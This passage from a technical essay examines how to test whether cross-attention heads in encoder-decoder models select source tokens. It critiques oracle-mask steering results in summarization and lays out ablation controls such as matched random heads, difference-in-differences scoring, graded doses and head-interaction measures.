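They also masked all 16 heads of a layer at once and compared the gain in ROUGE-1 recall (the share of the reference's words that the summary contains) with the sum of the gains from masking each head separately. The two differed, so Cao and Wang concluded that the heads may not find salient content independently and described them as having a strong collaborative effect.

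The uniform baseline complicates this too. The paper defines the effect of a group of heads as the score with oracle masks minus the score with flat attention. Flattening one head may do little harm because the other 15 in the layer still work, whereas flattening all 16 leaves none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the intact model scores 40. Applying the oracle mask to any one head raises the score to 40.2, and flattening that head instead lowers it to 39.8. Applying the mask to all 16 raises the score to 42, and flattening them all lowers it to 31.

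| | Gain from steering | Harm from flattening | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over 16 single heads | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| All 16 heads together | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |

The joint effect was much larger than the sum of the separate effects, but the whole excess came from the flattened baseline. Steering all the heads together gained less than the sum of the separate gains, so the benefits of steering overlapped. The real heads may well collaborate, but a joint effect measured this way doesn't establish it.

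### Oracle labels give away part of the answer

Even without the uniform baseline, the first term would have a problem, because the same reference summary supplies both the labels and the score. Suppose an article names three cities and the reference mentions only Leeds. The oracle mask hides the other two cities from the head. If the decoder uses anything this head passes on, "Leeds" becomes more likely and ROUGE goes up, whether or not the head favoured any city before masking. If the reference mentioned Sheffield instead, the same head would appear to be good at selecting Sheffield.

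A gain from the oracle mask is therefore evidence that the decoder uses what the head reads and that one can steer the output through the head, but not that the head selects those tokens without the mask. The comparison with the flattened run is even more uneven because only the oracle run uses information from the reference summary.

Restricting attention doesn't seem to help unless the restriction adds new information. *Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems* (2021) limited BART's cross-attention on CNN/DailyMail to a small set of "ideal" sentences, which could change at every output step. With five sentences, performance fell only slightly, even though those sentences held only about half of the attention weight. Much of the gain from an oracle mask therefore probably comes from the information its labels contain about the reference summary.

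### Predicted labels

A fairer test of steering uses salience labels predicted without the reference summary. For each dataset, Cao and Wang trained a tagger made of a frozen RoBERTa encoder (a pre-trained model that processes text but doesn't generate it) and a small network that estimates the probability that each source token is salient. A token stays visible if its probability exceeds a threshold of 0.20 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.24 for the New York Times or 0.18 for XSum. The masks are therefore lenient, since a token with an estimated 25% chance of being salient stays visible in all three datasets.

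| Dataset | Heads masked | ROUGE-1, BART | ROUGE-1, masked | ROUGE-2, BART | ROUGE-2, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | all 16 in layer 1 | 44.19 | 45.54 | 21.20 | 22.24 |
| New York Times | 12 in layer 3 | 53.00 | 53.52 | 36.31 | 36.69 |
| XSum | 12 in layer 3 | 45.36 | 45.35 | 22.30 | 22.31 |

The gains on CNN/DailyMail are statistically significant for both measures, but on the New York Times articles only the ROUGE-1 gain is significant. Cao and Wang write that masking consistently beat BART on all three datasets, but on XSum it made no difference. They attribute the differences between datasets to how much the summaries reuse the article's words. CNN/DailyMail summaries reuse more of them, and hiding the other words should matter most when the model copies. This explanation fits the order of the gains, though three datasets are too few to test it well.

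The single-head analysis favoured the top layers, but the final system unexpectedly masks heads in layer 1 or layer 3. The numbering doesn't explain this, since the paper states that layer 1 is the bottom layer, next to the word embeddings. Even if the list of chosen heads counted from zero, they would be in the second or fourth layer, still well below the top.

The top layer more likely lost its lead because the selection rule changed. For the final system, Cao and Wang added heads four at a time, in order of their earlier effects, and kept the set with the highest sum of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 on the analysis articles. This rule has no uniform baseline, so a layer no longer scores higher because making its attention uniform harms the summaries. If the top layer's lead came mostly from that harm, it would disappear under the new rule.

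However, the labels also changed. A tagger makes mistakes, and if it hides a needed word from the last layer, the mistake is hard to recover from because no later cross-attention can attend to that word. After a mistake in layer 1, eleven more layers can still attend to the whole article. Running the same selection with oracle labels would separate the two explanations, because prediction errors could not be the reason if a low layer still performed best.

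The largest improvement, on CNN/DailyMail, came from steering all 16 heads, so it doesn't single out any one of them. It suggests that one can steer the summary through the first layer as a whole.

With the chosen masks, the CNN/DailyMail analysis articles score 36.43 on ROUGE-1, about nine points below the test result. The analysis used a smaller beam, but that doesn't easily explain the gap, because the other two datasets scored slightly higher on their analysis articles than on their test articles. The low figure may be a misprint or reflect some other difference in settings. Either way, it is a reason not to compare absolute scores between the two parts of the study.

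### New articles, less data and human judges

Steering helped more on articles from a source the summarizer had not been fine-tuned on. Cao and Wang applied BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail to New York Times articles, using masks from a tagger trained on New York Times data. ROUGE-1 rose from 31.11 to 35.13. Taggers trained on only 10,000 and 100,000 articles did almost as well, at 34.98 and 34.71 respectively.

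The tagger has learned what New York Times summaries tend to include, so the mask gives the summarizer information it never learned. But a BART model fine-tuned on New York Times articles scores 53.00, and masking closed less than a fifth of the gap to that score. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in style and length, and from content the mask didn't convey.

The claim of data efficiency has a similar limitation. With masking, a summarizer and tagger trained on 30,000 CNN/DailyMail articles beat BART trained on all 287,188. This is useful in practice, but the masked system also contains a second pre-trained model that the unmasked one lacks. The comparison therefore shows the value of the whole system, but not whether the gain comes from cross-attention in particular.

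Three fluent English speakers compared 50 pairs of summaries, giving 150 ratings on each question.

| Question | Masked better | Unmasked better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 36.0% | 19.3% | 44.7% |
| Faithfulness to the article | 10.0% | 7.3% | 82.7% |

The judges agreed little on informativeness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Their preference for masked summaries is still some evidence, because they assessed content directly instead of counting words shared with a reference. For faithfulness, the difference was 15 ratings to 11, which is too small to count as an improvement.

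### Other ways of steering

No direct replication of the head-by-head analysis seems to exist, but later studies have steered cross-attention in related ways. *Controlling the Focus of Pretrained Language Generation Models* (Ji, Glass and colleagues, 2022) used sentences that people had highlighted, and added a positive number $s$ to the cross-attention scores of their tokens before the softmax. This multiplies each highlighted token's weight by $e^s$ before rescaling, so those tokens gain weight while the model can still attend to the rest of the article.

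On CNN/DailyMail, with a smaller BART model, boosting cross-attention to the highlighted sentences raised ROUGE-1 from 43.48 to 43.96 but lowered ROUGE-2 from 21.01 to 20.64. The scores barely changed even though the highlights had the same weakness as oracle labels: the annotators read the reference summary and then picked the sentences that matched it. In a dialogue task, where people chose the highlights and then wrote a reply to suit them, the same method raised ROUGE-1 from 17.02 to 21.10. Cross-attention can therefore carry information about which sentences a user has highlighted, at least when the desired output depends strongly on that choice.

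Ji and colleagues got a better summarization result by changing the encoder's internal vectors. They trained "focus vectors" that rescale and shift these vectors, with one setting for highlighted tokens and another for the rest, and left the model's own weights unchanged. ROUGE-1 rose to 45.92 and ROUGE-2 to 23.03. The comparison favours the focus vectors because they have thousands of trained values, while the attention boost has a single number to tune. Still, the same highlights raised ROUGE-1 about five times as much when applied through the encoder. An improvement from salience labels is therefore weak evidence that the model normally selects source tokens through cross-attention.

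The study also compared ways of finding the highlighted sentences automatically. One method picked the sentence that received the most attention, summed over all cross-attention heads, and chose a highlighted sentence for 40.31% of CNN/DailyMail articles. Another removed each sentence in turn and picked the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the reference summary. It chose a highlighted sentence for 64.43% of articles. Summing over all heads may hide a few that select sentences well among many that do not, so the attention result is weak evidence about the best individual heads.

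Chu and Lao (2026), in *HAS*, apply soft steering to video summarization and learn which heads to steer. An existing highlight detector gives each video frame a score $h$ between 0 and 1. For head $m$ in layer $\ell$, the method adds a bias to the attention score of every token from that frame:

$$\tilde A = A + g_{\ell,m}\,\beta_{\ell,m}\,\log(h + \epsilon)$$

Here $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is the steering strength, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the weight of a frame with $h = 0$ above zero. The bias multiplies the frame's unnormalized weight by $(h+\epsilon)^{g\beta}$. With $g\beta = 1$, it roughly halves the weight of a frame scored 0.5 relative to a frame scored 1. The highlights come from a separate detector, so they don't reveal the reference summary of the video under test.

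Chu and Lao learn the gates and strengths on held-out data by minimizing the loss on reference summaries, with the model frozen. This selects heads by how much steering them improves on the intact model, which is the first term of the decomposition without the second. A penalty on the sum of the gates is meant to limit the number of steered heads, but the bias depends only on the product $g\beta$. Training could therefore halve a gate and double its strength, which would halve that gate's penalty without changing the steering. Unless something also limits the strengths, a head with a small gate may still be important, so a ranking of heads should use the product. Even that ranking would measure how well heads respond to steering, not what they select without it.

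### When outside guidance makes translation worse

Giving cross-attention better information about the source doesn't always help. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) imposed attribution maps from a trained translation model on a new model during training. An attribution map estimates how much each source token contributed to each output token. They computed the maps with eight methods, including averaging attention weights and several methods based on gradients.

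The new models had six encoder and six decoder layers with eight heads each, and were trained on 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs. Before the softmax, the maps were either added to the attention scores, averaged with them, multiplied by them, or used in their place. The models also received maps at test time, made from the reference translation, so this was another oracle setting.

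In cross-attention, 78 of the 96 combinations of language pair, attribution method and operation gave a lower BLEU score than a model trained without maps.

| Operation | Combinations that lowered BLEU | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 21 of 24 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Average | 21 of 24 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Multiply | 12 of 24 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| Replace | 24 of 24 | 27.1 | none |

Replacing the scores did the most harm, probably because it gives all the heads the same attention pattern and prevents them from reading different parts of the source. Multiplying still uses the model's own scores and was the only operation that helped as often as it hurt.

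Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the maps become misaligned with the output. Each map has one column of scores for each token of the reference translation, in order. Suppose the reference begins "then there are suppliers" and the model writes "there are also suppliers". When the model is about to write its second word, "are", the map supplies the scores for "there", and when it is about to write "also", the map supplies those for "are". These scores point to the wrong source words, but the model learned to rely on the maps because teacher forcing kept the two sequences aligned during training. Scoring the same models under teacher forcing would test this, since the harm should largely vanish if misalignment causes it.

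The hypothesis would also explain why Cao and Wang's masks don't cause the same problem. Their mask is the same at every step, so it can't become misaligned when the summary departs from the reference. The studies also differ in that Cao and Wang changed one layer of a trained model, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained models from scratch with the maps in place. The translation results are therefore a reason for caution about imposing a pattern that changes at each step, but they don't contradict the summarization gains.

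The same maps had the opposite effect in the encoder's self-attention, where maps from the smaller of the two source models raised German-English BLEU from 25.82 to as much as 45.8, and French-English from 27.01 to 55.8. The encoder has no obvious use for a table that matches source tokens to output tokens. Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that the table makes information about the future output available to the whole source sequence, and maps computed from the reference contain a lot of this information. An oracle signal can thus raise the score by 20 points or more in a part of the model that doesn't select source tokens for the decoder.

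## Telling lost selection from general damage

Suppose an article reports that a company laid off 300 employees, and removing one cross-attention head makes the summarizer less likely to write "300". The decoder may have lost access to the "300" in the article, which would support the claim that the head selects source tokens. But the probability could also drop because later layers work badly without the head's usual output, whatever the source contains, or because the head helped with something most output words need, such as keeping the sentence grammatical. Each control below rules out only some of these explanations.

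### Matched random heads

Ablating randomly chosen heads in the same way shows how much damage losing similar heads does. The comparison is fair only if the random heads match the tested ones in number, attention type and layer. Michel and colleagues' translation model depended far more on cross-attention in its last layer than in its first three, so a last-layer head could seem unusually important compared with random heads from the whole decoder only because of its layer.

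Published studies vary in how closely their control heads match the tested heads. The random heads in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* match the tested heads in number but not in layer. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) draws its random heads from one chosen layer, then from other layers if that layer has too few. Matching the number of heads matters as much as matching their layer. In Mamba-2, which is not a Transformer, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) found that an apparent 4.8- to 6.4-fold difference between two groups of heads came from the sizes of the groups.

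Close matching becomes impossible when the tested heads fill most of a layer. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, studied groups of heads that help decoder-only models copy text. Each prompt repeats a block of 128 random tokens, and the study measures how much better the model predicts the second block than the first. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of this advantage. Ablating layer-matched random heads destroyed 90.5%, while ablating random heads matched only in number destroyed 2.9%, so how important the group looks depends on which control is used.

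The group held more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the layer-matched control had to include 222 of the tested heads. Its 90.5% is not evidence against the group for that reason. The number-matched control contains none of the tested heads, but its heads come from a different mix of layers, which could explain part of the contrast. Cross-attention experiments can run into the same problem. Cao and Wang's best oracle setting masked 15 of the 16 heads in a layer, leaving one head for a control.

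Overlap with the tested heads doesn't explain every case where removing control heads causes damage. In GPT-Neo, removing 32 random heads matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of the copying advantage, although only 2 of them were also in the tested group. Removing random heads matched only in number destroyed 63.5%. This model seems to lose its copying ability whichever heads one removes, so Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

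A few random draws can also mislead. Ablating one set of 24 heads in GPT-2 destroyed 13.5% of the advantage, compared with a median of 5.6% for five random sets, but one of those five destroyed 36.1%. More draws would help, but when testing a single cross-attention head, there are few other heads in the layer to draw. In a layer with 16 heads, a head picked at random has a 1 in 16 (about 6%) chance of being the most damaging, so ranking first in its layer is weak evidence by itself.

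The measured damage from an ablation also depends on where in the model it is measured. *Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 paper on how language models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, compared the effects of ablating target heads and baseline heads from the same layer. Ablating the target heads generally did more harm, but for some heads in earlier layers the difference had disappeared by the final layers. A control for source-token selection should therefore compare output probabilities as well as the decoder's internal state.

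Even if ablating the tested heads does much more harm than ablating random ones, this shows only that the tested heads matter, not what they do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) picked five heads in GPT-2 for a copying task and tested them on new examples. Ablating them reduced performance by 0.412 nats on average (a nat is a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws did as much harm. Yet after comparing the copying task with an unrelated one, the paper described the evidence that the heads were specific to copying as suggestive rather than conclusive.

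### Output words that do not depend on the source

The second control ablates the same head but scores different words. If the decoder has lost the right source tokens, words that depend on the source should become less likely, but words that follow from the target prefix should not. General damage should make both kinds of words less likely.

One way to separate source-determined words from the rest is to score the reference output twice under teacher forcing, once with its own source and once with an unrelated one. Words whose probability hardly changes, like "gentlemen" after "ladies and", can serve as the control. They should also be about as probable as the source-determined words in the intact model, because the same damage changes log-probability much less when a word is nearly certain. For example, if damage lowers the log-odds of every correct word by 1, a word with a probability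 of 0.60 falls to 0.36 and loses 0.52 in log-probability, while a word at 0.99 falls to 0.97 and loses only 0.02. If the control words were all nearly certain, uniform damage would look like a loss of source selection.

Wang's copying test includes this control, since nothing in the prompt helps the model predict the first block of random tokens. In GPT-2, ablating a group of 30 heads raised the loss on the second block from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, while the loss on the first block fell slightly, from 12.61 to 12.41. The model stopped copying but did not get worse at predicting the rest of the prompt.

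The same split can distinguish two changes that look alike in a summary score. Wang also deleted pairs of directions from GPT-2's residual stream. Deleting a pair chosen from the model's weights destroyed 92.3% of the copying advantage, and deleting the two directions of greatest variation in the model's activations destroyed 87.4%. But the first deletion raised the loss on the uncopyable block by only 0.28 nats and the second raised it by 5.84, so the second did much more general damage.

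Random tokens are a poor test of fluency, however, because the model predicts them badly even with all its heads intact. Wang therefore also measured the loss on ordinary text and found that removing the 30 heads raised it by 0.51 nats. Some of that increase may also come from lost copying, since ordinary text repeats names and phrases. A cleaner control than random tokens or ordinary text would be the words in a translation or summary that the preceding output is enough to predict.

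### Combining the two controls

Let $\Delta^{\text{src}}_h$ be the average loss of log-probability on source-determined words when head $h$ is gone, and $\Delta^{\text{oth}}_h$ the average loss on other words. Let $R$ stand for the matched random heads, averaged over draws. The combined measure is

$$D_h = \left(\Delta^{\text{src}}_h - \Delta^{\text{oth}}_h\right) - \left(\Delta^{\text{src}}_R - \Delta^{\text{oth}}_R\right)$$

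Economists call this kind of calculation a difference in differences. An invented example has two heads:

| Ablated | Loss on source-determined words | Loss on other words | Difference | $D_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Head B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Matched random heads | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | |

Ablating head B does more damage than ablating head A on both kinds of word. Head B would also score higher, by 0.52 to 0.42, if we compared only the damage on source-determined words with that from ablating random heads. The combined measure ranks head A higher because ablating head B does nearly as much damage on words that don't need the source.

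The comparison with random heads changes head A's score little in this example, but it matters when ablating almost any head does more damage on source-determined words than on others. If ablating random heads caused damage of 0.30 on source-determined words and 0.05 on the others, head A would score only 0.15.

The subtraction assumes that this difference in fragility stays the same however much damage an ablation does. That is doubtful for head B, whose loss on other words is nearly eight times that of the random heads. If the two losses instead grow in proportion, a loss of 0.55 on other words should come with a loss of 0.55 × 0.08/0.07 ≈ 0.63 on source-determined words. Head B's actual loss of 0.60 is slightly below that, so the 0.04 left after the subtraction may not be evidence of lost selection. For head A, the same calculation predicts 0.11, far below the observed 0.50. Ablating enough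 random heads to cause a loss on other words similar to the tested head's would give a more robust comparison.

Zeroing a head's output removes its plain average of the source as well as its selection of tokens, so it helps to compute $D_h$ again with uniform attention, which keeps the average. If head A scored 0.39 with its output zeroed and 0.35 with uniform attention, its choice of tokens would account for most of the loss. A score near zero with uniform attention would mean that the plain average was enough.

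### The same calculation on published results

We can try the formula on real heads using results from *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), though they are for Llama 3, a decoder-only model. The paper masks "retrieval heads", which copy facts from a long prompt. It ranks the heads on a separate test in which the model must find a planted sentence, so they weren't chosen on the questions below.

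Two of their tests correspond to the two kinds of word. In NQ-Swap, the prompt includes a document in which a different name has replaced the true answer, so the model must take its answer from the document to be marked correct. In closed-book Natural Questions, the model answers from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Heads masked | NQ-Swap | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
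| None | 60.62 | 29.04 |
| 10 retrieval heads | 42.92 | 28.81 |
| 10 random heads | 61.39 | 29.27 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 39.02 | 26.25 |
| 100 random heads | 54.71 | 23.96 |

With ten retrieval heads masked, the model loses 17.70 points on NQ-Swap and 0.23 on closed-book questions, a difference of 17.47. With ten random heads masked, it gains 0.77 and 0.23, so the difference in losses is −0.54. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a combined measure of 17.47 + 0.54 ≈ 18.0 points. The two tests have different baseline scores, but the contrast is just as clear in relative terms, since masking the retrieval heads lowers the NQ-Swap score by 29% and the closed-book score by less than 1%.

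Masking 100 random heads also does real harm, and it hurts closed-book answers more than masking 100 retrieval heads does. The combined measure is still 18.0, and it leaves out this extra damage, as intended.

Other scores from the same experiment show that a loss of factual consistency can go undetected when ROUGE is the only measure. Masking ten retrieval heads raised ROUGE-L on XSum summaries from 19.90 to 20.51 but lowered a measure of factual consistency from 47.61 to 36.56. Masking ten random heads lowered factual consistency to 44.52 on average.

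Damage can even improve a score. In the MemoTrap test, the model must follow an instruction instead of completing a familiar phrase from memory. Masking 100 random heads raised accuracy from 65.86% to 74.65%, perhaps because the damage weakened the model's memory of the phrases. An improvement after ablation can therefore show that the missing heads were selecting the wrong tokens only if ablating random heads doesn't produce the same improvement.

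### Random masks and borrowed masks

Steering experiments hide source tokens from a head instead of removing the head, so they need a different control. An oracle mask might improve a summary because it leaves the right tokens visible, or only because it leaves fewer tokens visible. A random mask that leaves the same number visible tests the second possibility.

But a random mask also differs from an oracle mask in where its visible tokens are. News articles put important facts near the top, and salient words come in clusters. A mask taken from another article of similar length keeps much of this pattern but is unrelated to the present article's content. Suppose the oracle mask raises ROUGE-1 by 2.0 points, the other article's mask raises it by 0.3 and a random mask lowers it by 1.5. Only 1.7 points of the oracle mask's gain would depend on which words the article's own labels mark. The 1.8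 points between the two control masks would come from where visible words tend to occur. Masks made from predicted labels need the same two controls.

A mismatched source can also test ablations. If the decoder receives an unrelated article while teacher forcing supplies the original summary, the right source tokens are already missing. Any further drop from ablating the head must therefore come from something other than losing those tokens.

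*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) uses a similar control in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It stops selected heads from attending to the image and compares the accuracy lost with matched images to the accuracy lost with mismatched ones. The paper also tests this control on sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, including every head in three neighbouring layers and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. These sets scored between −0.001 and 0.025 on the resulting measure, against 0.125 for the heads under study. Most of them did cause damage when stopped from attending to text, cutting accuracy by 0.23 to 0.78 on questions that text alone could answer.

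The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002, no better than their controls, so attention weight may be an unreliable way to shortlist cross-attention heads.

### Graded doses

Removing a head completely shows its effect at only one strength of ablation. Weakening it in steps, such as by reducing its attention on the right token from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, shows which words lose probability first. If the head selects source tokens, source-determined words should lose probability while other words are still almost unaffected. If both kinds lose probability together from the start, general damage is more likely.

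Varying the number of ablated heads also allows a comparison at equal overall damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, a 2026 paper on language models and brain recordings, recommends this after an ablation that severely damaged its models overall. The experimenter ablates more random heads until overall performance has fallen as far as it did with the tested heads, then compares the scores that matter. The results from Gema and colleagues come close to such a test. Masking 100 random heads lowered the score on closed-book questions by 5.08 points, far more than masking ten retrieval heads did, yet NQ-Swap accuracy was still almost 12 points higher than with the ten retrieval heads masked.

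The correlation between the number of heads ablated and performance is a poor summary of such a curve. On NQ-Swap it was −0.94 for random heads and −0.64 for retrieval heads, which makes random heads look more important. Ablating the first ten retrieval heads caused most of the damage, so the curve dropped at once and then stayed fairly flat, whereas ablating random heads lowered performance gradually.

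Ablating too much can also hide a specific effect, because once the ability is gone, further ablation adds only general damage. In Pythia-160m, Wang found that deleting two directions removed 95.8% of the copying advantage. Deleting four removed 96.2%, but increased the loss on ordinary text by a further 2.5 nats.

### Which source tokens reach the output

A drop in probability is indirect evidence of lost selection. A more direct test measures how much the output depends on a particular source token before and after the ablation. In the pronoun example, replacing "bat" with a noun that is masculine in German might lower the log-probability of "sie" by 1.2 in the intact model. If the same replacement lowers the log-probability by only 0.2 after a head is ablated, that head gave the decoder most of its access to the noun. If the drop is still 1.2, the decoder still receives the information,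 and any fall in the overall probability of "sie" has another cause.

Attention weights can't replace this measurement. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compared cross-attention with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the audio affects the output. In an encoder-decoder model for English speech, the attention weights of single heads generally correlated weakly with the maps. Averaging over heads raised the correlation, but the highest value reported was 0.588. A shift in attention after ablation may therefore be a poor guide to which parts of the source now affect the output.

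One advantage of replacing source content over deleting it is that the experimenter can predict the new output. *SpeechSplice* (2026) changes how encoder-decoder speech synthesizers pronounce a name by replacing the encoder's vectors for that name. In one of these synthesizers, T5Gemma-TTS, the paper kept the source length fixed and masked cross-attention only to the name's positions. The result supported the idea that the decoder reads the name through those positions. This experiment tested cross-attention as a whole, but the same narrow mask would work on one head at a time.

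### Restoring the original output

Restoring a head's original output is first of all a check on the code. If an experimenter ablates one head and then restores the output recorded from the intact run, the score should return exactly to its original value. If it doesn't, the code has changed something else.

Restoration is more informative when the source has changed. For example, replacing "bat" with a noun whose translation is masculine may switch the decoder's pronoun from "sie" to "er". The experimenter then restores only one head's output from the original run. If the pronoun switches back to "sie", that head's output carries enough information to determine it. General damage is unlikely to produce this result because it would not specifically favour the pronoun that was correct for the original source.

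This reverses what *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes as the usual form of activation patching, which inserts activations from a run on altered input into a run on the original. Both versions show that a head carries information, but not that it favoured the noun over other tokens, because even an equal-weight average of the source tokens changes when one noun replaces another.

### Passing one control and failing another

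*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows why random controls aren't enough. For six tasks and five decoder-only models, it looked for circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. It compared each circuit with random components of the same number and types from outside it:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

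Circuits clearly passed this test for five of the six tasks. The paper then tested each task with the circuits found for the other tasks ablated. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more when the circuits were found with a different method. The circuits were therefore important, but mostly to the tasks in general rather than to the specific task each was found for.

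Circuits built from single feed-forward units instead of whole components had a gap of 29.4 points with one method and 26.8 with the other. Whole components were therefore too coarse to show specificity.

A small gap could also arise if both ablations push accuracy down to its minimum, but a further test in the paper makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Ablating only the components unique to one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception. When its unique components were ablated, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

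The result doesn't transfer directly to cross-attention heads, since feed-forward blocks make up much of these circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks. The same test can still be used on cross-attention heads. For example, a head that seems to select nouns for pronoun translation should also be tested on numbers and names. If it matters equally for all three, it may be a general route for source information rather than a selector of nouns.

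### A double dissociation in cross-attention

Damage can impair one task and not another simply because the first is more fragile. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task X but not task Y, and another impairs Y but not X. A difference in fragility can't explain both results.

The closest cross-attention example comes from image generation. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained models to draw two shapes from captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". A diffusion transformer refines a whole image from noise over several steps, unlike an encoder-decoder that writes text one token at a time. But the caption affects the image only through cross-attention, as a source sentence affects a translation.

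One experiment blocked individual heads from reading particular words in the caption. When head 8 in layer 2 could no longer read the words for spatial relations, the share of images with the right arrangement fell from 67% to 33%. When head 3 in layer 4 could no longer read the words for objects, the share with the right shapes fell from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect on either score. These narrow changes are better evidence about selection than removing whole heads, because each head could still read the rest of the caption.

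This is not a complete double dissociation. Wang, Fan and Pan describe each effect as specific, but they don't report the shape score after the change to the relation head or the arrangement score after the change to the object head. The two changes also differ in both which head is changed and which words it can't read. A full test would block each head from each kind of word and report both scores every time.

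The scoring program checks the arrangement only after it finds both correct objects, so an image with a wrong shape also fails on arrangement. The change to the object head should therefore lower both scores even if the model still handles spatial relations correctly. Scoring the arrangement only in images with the correct objects would avoid this problem.

The clearest results came from a model whose caption tokens had fixed random vectors, so no token's vector carried information about the others. When Wang, Fan and Pan used T5, a text encoder that blends information across the caption, hiding the relation words had little effect because the model had learned to get the spatial relation mainly from the word for the second shape. Hiding that word lowered the scores for shape, colour matching and arrangement by 50%. With another encoder, CLIP, removing two relation heads moved the arrangement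 score towards chance but also affected shape and colour somewhat.

Encoders in translation and summarization mix context too, so the effects of cross-attention heads there may overlap in the same way.

### Reading the results together

These readings assume matched random controls and enough test sentences to distinguish a small effect from noise.

| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Source-determined words lose probability under both zeroing and uniform attention, while other words barely change | The decoder relies on this head to favour some source tokens |
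| Source-determined words lose probability under zeroing but not under uniform attention | The decoder needs source information from the head, but a plain average is enough |
| Uniform attention does harm but zeroing does not | The head was probably idle, and flattening it added unwanted content |
| Source-determined and other words lose probability equally | General damage |
| Matched random heads do as much harm as the tested head | The layer or model is fragile, unless the control shares heads with the tested set |
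| A mask from another article helps as much as the article's own mask | Position or a shorter list of visible tokens explains the improvement |
| The right word loses probability, but changing its source token affects it as much as before | The source information still arrives, so the harm has another cause |
| Restoring the head's output after a change to the source brings back the original word | The head carries enough information to determine that word |
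| Two heads each harm a different kind of word and spare the other | The heads carry different source information, and fragility alone can't explain it |
| Removing the head changes nothing | No firm conclusion, because other heads may make up for it |

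## Removing heads in groups, and how other heads compensate

A head may select source tokens even if removing it changes nothing. Another head may read the same tokens, so the decoder still gets them, or later components may compensate for the missing output. Removing both heads together reveals the duplicate. The experimenter has to measure what later components contribute before and after the removal to find out whether they compensated.

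### Redundant and cooperative heads

Let $\Delta_A$ be the log-probability that the right word loses without head $A$, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the loss without heads $A$ and $B$. The interaction of the two heads is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

Two invented cases show what the sign means. In the pronoun example, suppose two heads both read "bat" when the decoder should write "sie". In "Er hört morgen auf" ("he stops tomorrow"), suppose one head reads "hört" and the other reads "auf". "Hört" alone means "hears", so the decoder needs both halves of the verb to write "stops".

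| | Both heads read "bat" | One reads "hört", one reads "auf" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right word, intact model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Without either one of the heads | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Without both | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Loss from each single removal | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Loss from the joint removal | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Interaction | +0.59 | −1.86 |

The heads that read "bat" are redundant. Removing both causes nearly seven times the sum of the separate losses, so a sweep that removes one head at a time would miss them. The verb heads depend on each other, so removing either does almost all the damage. A sweep would find both, but adding up their effects would overstate the harm. When measuring losses, redundant heads have a positive interaction and cooperating heads have a negative one. The signs are reversed for gains from steering, as in the summarization experiments, where heads whose gains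 overlap have a negative interaction.

The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the log-odds of a word whose log-odds are 4. Removing one leaves 2 and removing both leaves 0, so the effects add up exactly on this scale. Removing one head lowers the log-probability by 0.109 and removing both lowers it by 0.675, which gives an interaction of +0.457. The two heads look redundant on this scale only because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. Computing the interaction on both scales is therefore safer, as is comparing it with the interaction between matched random pairs of heads, since the effects of general damage may not add up either.

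### Searching for groups

Testing every pair among 48 heads takes 1,128 joint runs, and the 640 cross-attention heads of Whisper large-v3 would take 204,480. Testing pairs would still miss a group of three heads if any one of them can select the source token without the other two. There are too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers use shortcuts.

| Method | Cost for 48 heads | Changes the model's weights |
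|---|---|---|
| Rank once, then remove heads in that order | 48 runs after the ranking | no |
| Sequential backward selection | 1,176 runs | no |
| Learned gates | one training run per penalty strength | usually |
| Every possible group | about 281 trillion runs | no |

Ranking heads only once takes little compute but mishandles redundancy. Suppose removing either of the two heads that read "bat" on its own lowers performance by 0.05, and removing a third, unrelated head lowers it by 0.10. Removing heads in ranked order then takes out both "bat" heads first, which lowers performance by 0.69.

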